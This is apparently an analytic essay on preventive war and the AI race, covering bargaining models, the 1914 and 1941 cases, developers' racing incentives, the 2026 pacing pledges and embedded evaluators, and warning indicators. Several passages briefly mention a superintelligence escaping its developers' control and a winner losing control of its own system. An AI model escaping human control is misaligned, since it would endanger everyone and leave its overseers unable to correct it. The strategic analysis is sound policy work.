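*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces the distinction between attacking for gain and attacking for safety to Thomas Hobbes, who named reputation as a third motive. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008; journal version 2010) combines gain and safety in one model. Two groups choose between peace and attack in each period, and an attack by either ends the peace for good.

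Let *V* be the value of lasting peace, *F* the payoff from attacking a peaceful rival, *W* the payoff when both sides attack, and *S* the payoff from suffering a surprise attack. The temptation to attack a peaceful rival is *F* − *V*. The fear that drives preemption is *W* − *S*, which is how much better off a side is if it also attacks when its rival does.

If both sides know all the payoffs, peace can last whenever *V* is at least *F*, and fear plays no part. Chassang and Padro i Miquel then suppose that each side sees the value of peace with a tiny private error. For two equally armed sides, they prove that peace now survives only if *V* − *F* is greater than *W* − *S*. Fear matters here because neither side can be quite sure how the other reads the situation, even if both have almost perfect information. In the first-strike game both differences are 1, so peace is exactly on the boundary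 between lasting and failing. If the payoff from suffering a surprise attack were −1 instead of 0, peace would fail, and the threshold for striking would drop from one half to one third.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel also show that adding weapons to both sides can make peace less secure. In another invented example, *V* is 3, *F* is 2, *W* is 1 and *S* is 0.5. Peace survives because *V* − *F* is 1 and *W* − *S* is only 0.5. New weapons then make every kind of war worse, but they hurt the victim of a surprise attack most, so *F* falls to 1.8, *W* to 0.8 and *S* to −0.6. Striking a peaceful rival is now less attractive, but peace fails because *V* − *F* has risen only to 1.2, while *W* − *S* has risen to 1.4. They find that extremely destructive weapons, such as nuclear bombs, tend to keep the peace because everyone loses about equally however the war starts. Weapons that mainly hurt the side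 that waited are more dangerous. AI-assisted sabotage would be one of these if it could cripple a rival's ability to reply in kind.

Unequal strength can reduce both sides' incentive to preempt, which is perhaps the model's least expected result. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. But the weaker side must still be strong enough to make an unprovoked attack on it unprofitable. The model also assumes that neither side's strength changes over time, so the result does not apply to a state that expects to fall further behind every year.

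### The spiral model and the deterrence model

How B reads A's behaviour also affects *q*. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models. In the *spiral model*, a state arms or makes threats because it wants to be safe. Its rival, which also wants only to be safe, takes this as preparation for an attack and responds in kind, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. In the *deterrence model*, an aggressor attacks because its opponent looks weak, and concessions encourage it. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, both models blame a government that wrongly expects a policy to win compliance. That policy is firmness in the spiral model and appeasement in the deterrence model.

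The spiral results from the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. If A moves its AI laboratories underground so that B cannot sabotage them, B may conclude that A is preparing a breakthrough that nobody could stop.

Jervis thought spirals happen partly because governments do not understand them. Baliga and Sjöström's theorem shows that understanding a spiral may not be enough to prevent it, since the governments in their model understand it fully and arm anyway. If B has misread A, a better explanation of A's conduct might lower *q*. But B may already accept that A is probably peaceful and still be unwilling to risk its survival on the chance that A is not.

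An analyst cannot use Baliga and Sjöström's mathematics to judge whether a spiral or a failure of deterrence is more likely. They say that they assume mutual distrust, and so cannot settle the old argument over whether the United States should have been friendly or tough towards the Soviet Union.

### Germany in 1914

Germany's leaders expressed both beliefs before the First World War. In December 1912 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable, "and the sooner the better". Russia then began expanding its army, aiming to finish by 1917. The foreign secretary later said that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win one. In July, according to the diary of his adviser Kurt Riezler, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg said that the future belonged to Russia, which kept growing and weighed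 on Germany like a nightmare. Historians disagree about whether Riezler later rewrote the diary's July entries, so even this much-studied case depends on testimony that may be coloured by hindsight.

Scholars disagree more about which belief led to war. Baliga and Sjöström quote Jervis's view, an account of reciprocal fear, that each continental power expected a major advantage from striking first, so even a state that preferred peace felt great pressure to attack. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), gives priority to the belief in decline. He argues that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a deep and inevitable decline, and that German leaders in July 1914 wanted a general war and manoeuvred to make Russia look like the aggressor. The German historian Fritz Fischer put more weight on Germany's ambition to become a world power, which is closer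 to a calculated motive. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) divides responsibility among several governments.

Scott Sagan argued in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that states needed offensive plans in 1914 partly to rescue exposed allies. France, for example, counted on a Russian attack to draw German troops away. Many earlier writers had blamed the haste of that summer on generals who wrongly believed that the attacker always has the advantage. On Sagan's account, a state may have good reasons for a posture that makes everyone else nervous.

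What German leaders said before the crisis supports Copeland's view that fear of Russia's growth mattered a great deal in Berlin. It is harder to show that they wanted a general war rather than merely accepted the risk of one. Germany's motive matters for prediction. A few weeks of calm might have prevented war if Germany acted mainly from fear of an imminent attack, but if it mainly feared decline, the calm would have used up some of the time it thought it had left.

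### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had begun to occupy French Indochina. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil, most of which came from America. Japan had about two years of oil in reserve. Its navy was roughly 70% as strong as the American navy, and its planners expected that figure to fall to about 30% by 1944 as American shipyards finished the ships they were building. At a conference before the Emperor in November, Prime Minister Tojo warned that Japan would become a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it waited. Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, had said that Japan was doomed if it did not fight and might be ruined even if it did.

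This is a very pure form of the decline belief. The hostility belief was weaker, because few people in Tokyo expected an unprovoked American invasion. People there expected economic pressure to force Japan to give up its conquests. War was unavoidable only if Japan stayed in China, and its leaders refused to question whether it should. An analyst who hears that conflict is inevitable should ask what the speaker would have to give up to avoid it.

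In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), Sagan finds that Japan's leaders attacked Pearl Harbor after a long and painful debate in Tokyo between two repugnant alternatives. He disputes accounts that treat the attack as madness, and regards the outcome as a failure of deterrence on both sides. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, had said that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Japan's leaders hoped at best that early victories would persuade the Americans to accept a compromise peace. They were willing to attack without good odds because they saw no good prospects in waiting.

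Neither of Jervis's models fits Japan well. American pressure hastened the war, as the spiral model predicts, but the United States was responding to real Japanese conquests and had good reason to think that doing nothing would invite more.

### What certainty does to judgement

The leaders discussed so far weighed their chances correctly, given what they believed. Two lines of psychological research suggest that people who think they are trapped also weigh their chances differently.

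Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people tend to accept risks to avoid losses but refuse similar risks to make gains. When they offered students a choice between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% chose the gamble, though its expected loss was larger, at 3,200. When the same sums were gains, 80% chose the certain 3,000.

A government facing certain subjugation is in a similar position. Suppose *q* is 1, *L* is 100, *K* is 30 and *p* is 0.2. If B waits, it loses 100 for certain. If it strikes, it loses 30 + 0.8 × 100 = 110 on average, so waiting has the lower expected loss. But striking also offers one chance in five of losing only 30, and leaders who behave like Kahneman and Tversky's students might well take it. Students' answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence about how a cabinet with staff papers and months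 to argue would decide. Still, an error of this kind would make a desperate B more dangerous than the rule implies.

Overconfidence can have the same effect. Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney argue in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011) that people are fairly even-handed while choosing between options, but become biased once they believe the choice has been made. They then look for ways to carry out the plan and stop asking whether it is wise. Leaders who come to see war as imminent therefore grow more confident of winning, even if the military situation has not changed. One of their cases is 1914. In the terms of the rule, B's estimate of *p* rises as *q* approaches 1, so the rival that feels most cornered may also overrate its chances. Japan fits only partly, because several of its leaders remained pessimistic to the end.

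Nuclear weapons ought to discourage the belief that war is unavoidable. In an article on war and misperception, Jervis doubted that the errors that led to past wars could do so again when statesmen know how destructive a war would be. But he added that, late in a deep conflict, leaders might come to see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the damage.

### How often frightened states strike first

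History suggests that fear of an imminent attack seldom starts a war. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examined the wars between states since 1816 and found three that were preemptive, meaning that they began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon. These were the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

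China sent its army into Korea as American-led forces approached its border and Mao feared that they might not stop there. Israel struck in 1967 after Egypt had moved troops into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Reiter argues that such wars are rare mainly because the state that shoots first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies' support. Israel did not strike first on the morning of the 1973 war partly for this reason, although its government knew by then that an attack was coming.

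His count is a good reason to start with a low estimate when someone claims that B is about to lash out in fear. But it is weaker evidence about the AI race than it seems. His three wars exclude Pearl Harbor because Japan was trying to forestall a future decline, not an American attack expected within days. If Copeland is right, the First World War may also have been an attempt to forestall decline, and the same may be true of most first moves in an AI race. The political consequences that restrained Israel would also be much milder for a state that corrupts a training run and denies it.

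### Which beliefs about AI would make a rival desperate

Rendall and colleagues describe the development most likely to frighten a rival as an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then even better at building the next ones. The cycle might extend to designing and manufacturing chips. They write that its early stages are arguably already visible in the work AI coding agents do for AI developers.

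Belief in an intelligence explosion would make B desperate only if B also believed that A's lead would last, that A would use it to subjugate B, and that a strike would become harder later. But Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spying could make any lead short-lived.

Fairly small changes in these beliefs can have a large effect. In an earlier example, a 50% chance for each of three steps (a decisive advantage is possible, A is on track to get it, A would use it against B) gave a combined chance of 12.5%. If B's leaders raise each estimate to 80%, the combined chance is 51%, above the 40% threshold used in that example. A single impressive demonstration by one of A's laboratories could raise both of the first two estimates.

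B would also struggle to check whether its fears were justified. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead. One of them could enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and both could go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker states losing ground might be tempted to automate their nuclear launch decisions, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

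There is little sign that China's leaders now think conflict is unavoidable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects this view to last because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give anyone absolute power. He concedes that leaders who came to believe in one decisive threshold could behave very differently.

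Gradual progress is less reassuring than Mazarr suggests. Russia's army was growing gradually before 1914, and Japan could calculate month by month how much oil it had left. Neither Berlin nor Tokyo needed a sudden shock to conclude that its time was running out. Both feared a trend they saw no way to reverse, and Beijing could see a steadily widening American lead in AI the same way.

### Is the period before AGI the most dangerous?

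Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in a long period when states are unsure of one another's capabilities, intentions and red lines. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, when deep uncertainty on both sides contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks the uncertainty could be worse with AI, because much of the progress is hidden in private code, data and computing clusters, and because companies may act on motives their governments do not share.

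She concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer than reaching it slowly, provided the main governments can follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of computing and similar evidence. AGI might then help leaders misread each other less often by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. He and Kreps also disagree about timing. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while he expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right, her ambiguous period will be short without anyone hurrying. AGI's arrival might not end the ambiguity, however. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers say AGI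 is already here, so governments may still be arguing about whether a rival has it long after the rival does.

The game theory supports part of Kreps's case. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads because governments are unsure of each other, and in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's, it spreads because they cannot be certain they see the same situation. Better information about A's intentions could stop that process. But the information Kreps wants to share is mostly about capabilities, and a government's belief that it is declining does not depend on ignorance. Japan's estimate of its future naval strength was broadly correct, and the commitment problem can lead to war even when both sides know everything. If B could watch A's systems begin to improve themselves, it would have less reason to fear a surprise but more reason to think its last chance to strike had come.

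## How AI developers model their rivals

Information about a rival's capabilities can make companies more reckless, much as it can frighten governments. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a still-cited model of early deployment, the usual first move for a company.

### How much safety a team gives up

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. If that team's safety level is 0.7, its system has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

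Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think AI researchers are close to this position, because they know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If all teams have safety *s* and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds a risk of *ε*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team is fully careful.

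If every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. When the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth less than *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* measures how much the runner-up minds losing to the leader. The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete when *s* = Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses that level. This means a leader who is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks with safety.

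With *µ* at 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the model, ignorance is always safest, though public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. Less enmity also makes the race safer in every case. Enmity is the only part of the model that reflects a team's view of its rivals, and it concerns what they would do if they won. Every team acts on calculation, and none expects a rival to attack.

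The teams learn about each other's capability but never about each other's safety precautions. The result is therefore a reason to be careful about publishing how close a company is to a breakthrough, but it doesn't count against inspecting a rival's precautions.

### Why launch an unsafe system?

In Tan's model, the source of the "suicide region", the first of two players to launch is the leader. *V* is the value of AGI, *I* is what the leader spends to launch, and *S* is the share of the value that goes to the follower. The system is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it isn't safe, each player loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

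- leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both lines and cancels, so leading is better than following whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* > *I*. But launching has a positive expected value only if *V* is greater than [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*], a threshold that rises with *D*. The suicide region is the range of *V* between the two thresholds.

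In an invented example, *π* is 0.5, *V* is 100, *I* is 10, *S* is 0 and *D* is 200. The leader expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60 and the follower expects −100. Leading is better by 40, so a company launches its system even though it knows the system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. If *D* is 2,000, the payoffs are −960 and −1,000, and leading is still better by 40.

### Which assumptions drive the result

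Tan's follower faces a rival that has already launched. Before that point, a company has to judge whether its rival will launch at all, and the size of the disaster matters again if there is some chance that it won't. Suppose the rival will launch with probability *h* if the company waits, and that both get 0 if neither launches. Waiting is then worth −100*h* in the example, so the company should launch only if *h* is above 60%. With *D* at 2,000, *h* has to be above 96%.

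Tan's players each assume their rival will accelerate, and on that assumption each is right to launch. But if both expect restraint, each is right to wait, since a payoff of 0 is better than −60. His arithmetic shows what follows from believing that the rival will launch, but it doesn't show whether that belief is true.

The winner-takes-all assumption is easier to check. With *S* at 0.4, leader and follower both expect −80 in the example, and the incentive to go first disappears. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons to expect that the loser would not lose everything. Catching up with the frontier may be easier than pushing it forward, partly because a follower can train its system on the outputs of the leader's. Spies can also steal the leader's model. The paper puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only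 the top level would stop a determined and well-resourced state.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, Amodei thinks the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Leads that short suggest that *S* is well above zero today. An intelligence explosion could change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a rapid advance would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system.

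Tan also assumes that nobody can punish the leader. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state with a secure arsenal survives if it waits, so a more destructive war raises the threshold for a first strike. But a state that feared a rival's AGI could sabotage or attack the project. If the leader in the example expected retaliation to lower its payoff by another 50, launching would be worth −110 and it would rather follow. A company can't retaliate like this against a competitor, though a court or regulator might impose a penalty with the same effect. Tan proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they launch without a safety certificate.

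The assumption of a shared catastrophe fits a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control. It fits less well when a failure mainly harms the launching company and its customers, because any part of *D* that falls only on the leader does not cancel.

Relaxing the assumptions doesn't always help, however. If a company thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by *D* times the difference in *π*. If it puts *π* at 0.5 for itself and 0.4 for the rival, this "saviour premium" is 20 when *D* is 200 and 200 when *D* is 2,000. The premium applies even if the rival seems careless rather than hostile. The people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to launch, and Tan concludes that a limited disaster could speed up the race.

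### What developers have said about their rivals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in contention, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". As Rendall and colleagues describe his plan, America would build a healthy lead, use part of it for safety if necessary, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

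Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would not start a preventive war in the meantime. It is also hard to reconcile his view that China is determined enough to make the race unavoidable with his view that it is calculating enough to accept American terms once it has fallen behind.

By 2025 the heads of leading laboratories were making a milder version of the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI also opposed some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. These statements imply that the race with China is unavoidable and that only its winner is undecided.

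Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, as writing in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". This shows that he wants rivals slowed but very little about what he thinks they intend, since such actions would make sense against either a calculating rival or a desperate one.

Amodei seems to model companies and authoritarian states differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", implying that those powers will build it whatever Anthropic does. He blames commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom" among companies, but thinks a company can start a "race to the top" by making safety profitable.

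Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes an example from Dario Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. A competitor that responds this way is calculating, and not very dangerous. Mowshowitz thinks the strategy also encourages others to race to superintelligence, because Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to set an example.

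Amodei believes powerful AI is coming, but an analyst should not infer that he also believes conflict over it is unavoidable. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him in January calling humanity's transition to very powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he wrote that the size of the risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology.

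Statements like these are weak evidence of what executives privately believe, because companies can benefit from making them. Warning of a foreign threat helps a company that wants looser rules, and calling for caution can help one that is already ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf also rejects the premise behind much of the race talk, writing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

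### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race goes well beyond the evidence about China. He concludes, in a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite his finding that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and resources supports it.

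In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies and other actors as power brokers in the "AI race". Drawing on it, Rendall and colleagues write that a race would promote secrecy, making public debate harder, and would obstruct cooperation on safety research. They add that the technology industry does much of the lobbying for the race story. Some of its promoters probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat, as interest groups with privileged information did in earlier arms races.

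Much of the evidence against a race is the absence of things a race should produce. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers still published many frontier models for anyone to download. American conduct has also been inconsistent. The US government allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the race would decide its survival would hardly do that.

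On balance the evidence suggests that Beijing was not racing to superintelligence, though there is some evidence the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and they limit their own claim to what China says and does in public. A secret programme could escape notice for a while, although the computing power it needed would be hard to hide. The evidence is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do if it came to believe that Washington was racing.

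That possibility matters because the race story could be self-fulfilling. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a plain-language version of the suicide-region argument, according to which Washington and Beijing both understand that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. If American officials accept that description of Beijing and speed up, they give Beijing a reason to fear an American lead more than unsafe AGI.

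Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small game to argue against racing. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is not the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a side that even slightly suspects its rival will race should race too, because racing gets it the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back, and 1 more if the rival races. Their case therefore needs racing alone to be somewhat worse than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a side would race only if it put the chance of its rival racing above one third. They would add that this chance isn't fixed, because a side that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

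### The pacing pledges of September 2026

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the three steps Amodei proposed in his September essay. Companies would accept outside evaluators on their premises, democratic governments and the industry would together regulate the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also accept evaluators, with the same employee-level access. The two companies promised each other inspection but did not commit to a particular speed.

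Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. It adds that no standards exist yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

A competitor can see much less of a developer's work than independent evaluators can, because it learns only what the evaluators publish. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic will withhold some information relevant to its safety work because it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

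In November METR published an analysis from a separate review that had begun before the pledge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that revealing the causes of the speedup could give others a roadmap for going faster. This is the danger Armstrong and colleagues described, but the partial disclosure also has a drawback, because competitors now know that Anthropic has sped up and can't see why.

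On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement the companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz fears the company is retreating from its promise, but he acknowledges that the pilot could lead to fuller access.

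At the end of November Anthropic announced measures closer to an actual slowdown. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company had postponed initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also barred each new frontier model from research on its successors for 14 days. According to Diario TI, Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

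A company that believed in the suicide region would not delay its next model unilaterally. Anthropic may think its rivals are not about to win everything, or it may be far enough ahead to spare six weeks. Its other conduct doesn't settle the matter. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a critic's list that includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of the company's unilateral commitment to stop if it could not show its models were safe enough, and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered by citing decisions that had cost the company money, such as refusing to sell to companies based in China.

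None of these arrangements lets American companies see inside Chinese laboratories, or the reverse. In November Amodei asked for a law requiring every American frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. He would combine it with chip export controls and limits on China's remote access to data centres. The plan would assure American competitors that nobody will use a pause to get ahead, but Beijing could just as easily see American companies agreeing to slow down together while their government keeps China from catching up.

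## Which signals count as warnings

Intelligence services that watch for war usually list in advance the steps a rival would take before attacking, then look for them. Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, explained the method in a classified handbook, a shortened version of which was published in 2002 as *Anticipating Surprise*. She called each listed step an *indicator* and evidence that the rival is taking it an *indication*. The Soviet RYAN programme, which looked for signs of a Western nuclear attack in the early 1980s, used the same kind of list.

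Grabo's indicators come from three sources: logic and long precedent, the particular rival's military doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. An army preparing to advance needs fuel near the front, and an intelligence service that has watched that army before will know which depots to photograph. An analyst of the AI race has little except logic to draw on, because no state has published a doctrine for attacking AI projects or openly attacked one to stop its progress. Any list of AI warnings is therefore much less reliable than a list of military ones.

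### Signs from soldiers and diplomats

Two other writers add to Grabo's list. Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) describes how an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other. Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) argues that states are more likely to fight when they see a window of opportunity closing. Van Evera was explaining why wars happen, so treating "now or never" talk as a warning is an inference from his work. The motives in the table are also inferences.

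| Sign | Basis | Motive it points to | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation of troops and supplies | Proposed by Grabo | Either | An exercise, or a bluff to win concessions |
| Dispersal of forces, such as missile launchers leaving their bases | Proposed by Grabo | Desperate, if B expects to be hit | Protection against a strike by A |
| Higher alert, or local commanders gaining authority to fire | Alerts proposed by Grabo; command authority inferred from Bracken | Desperate, if B expects to lose its capital | A drill, or a reply to A's own alert |
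| Evacuation of citizens, diplomats or officials | Proposed by Grabo | Either | A quarrel with the host country |
| Talks broken off | Proposed by Grabo | Desperate, if B no longer names a price | Domestic politics, or a bargaining tactic |
| Leaders' talk of inevitable war, closing windows or "now or never" | Inferred from Van Evera | Desperate | Rallying voters or defending a budget |

Good analysts have wrongly accepted innocent explanations for warning signs. In early October 1973 the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, two days before those countries attacked Israel. Israeli intelligence noticed the flights, but Egypt had expelled thousands of Soviet advisers the year before, so another quarrel between Moscow and its clients seemed a possible explanation.

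A breakdown in talks is an unreliable warning, because an attacker has good reason to keep talking. In November 1941 American codebreakers read a message telling Japan's envoys in Washington that after a deadline on the 29th things were "automatically going to happen". On the 28th Tokyo told the envoys that the talks were in effect over but not to give that impression. The secret deadline was a much better warning than anything the diplomats did in public.

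In the winter of 2021–22, American and French intelligence services disagreed about what Russia's build-up around Ukraine meant. The Americans predicted an invasion, and by late January officials were telling reporters that Russia had moved blood supplies near the border, which an exercise would hardly need. The French could see the troops too, but General Thierry Burkhard, head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected a conquest to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options. They had in effect estimated *K*, the cost of striking, and assumed that Moscow's estimate was similar.

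### Signs from the AI race

Writers on the AI race have mostly proposed ways to monitor the technology rather than ways to detect a coming attack. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds for frontier systems. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which each imagined crisis is also a "signpost" on the way to transformative AI. A could not tell from either set of signs that B was preparing to strike.

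Other works describe dangers or causes from which an analyst can infer indicators. Beall's talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* describes dangers that include war over Taiwan's chip factories, the assassination of AI scientists and cyberweapons that corrupt training runs. Burdette and Demelash offer variables that make preventive war more likely rather than a list of signs to look for. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts growing secrecy in American AI among the steps towards a catastrophic confrontation, but a forum post is weak support for an indicator.

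Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient so that nobody gains much by attacking it. Following their advice might look like preparation for war, because it would involve hardening and dispersing data centres, as a government would do if it were getting ready to survive retaliation.

| Sign | Basis | What it may point to | Innocent explanation |
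|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden secrecy about research | Inferred from *Please Don't Win the AI Race* | A breakthrough; either motive | Trade secrets, or fear of theft |
| Concentration of computing power | Proposed by CNAS as an input to AGI, not as a sign of attack | Capability; no motive by itself | Demand for ordinary AI services |
| State takeover of laboratories | Inferred from the comparison with the Manhattan Project | A drive for AGI; either motive | Industrial policy, or better security |
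| Hardening or moving of data centres | Inferred from Frelinger and Mueller | Calculated, if B is cutting the cost of retaliation; desperate, if it expects attack | Resilience, or cheaper electricity |
| Claims that a decisive advantage is near | Inferred from Burdette and Demelash | Desperate, if B says it about A | Fundraising or lobbying |
| Published strike options | Inferred from Beall | Calculated | Think tanks study unlikely events |
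| Intrusions into A's AI infrastructure | Inferred from Beall | Calculated | Espionage |
| Moves around Taiwan's chip industry | Inferred from Beall | Either | The dispute over Taiwan itself |

Sudden secrecy has revealed a weapons project before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right about the project, but he could not tell from the silence whom the bomb was for. The same inference would be harder now because AI companies already withhold a lot for commercial reasons. An analyst would need to see a change that competition does not explain, such as university researchers going silent together.

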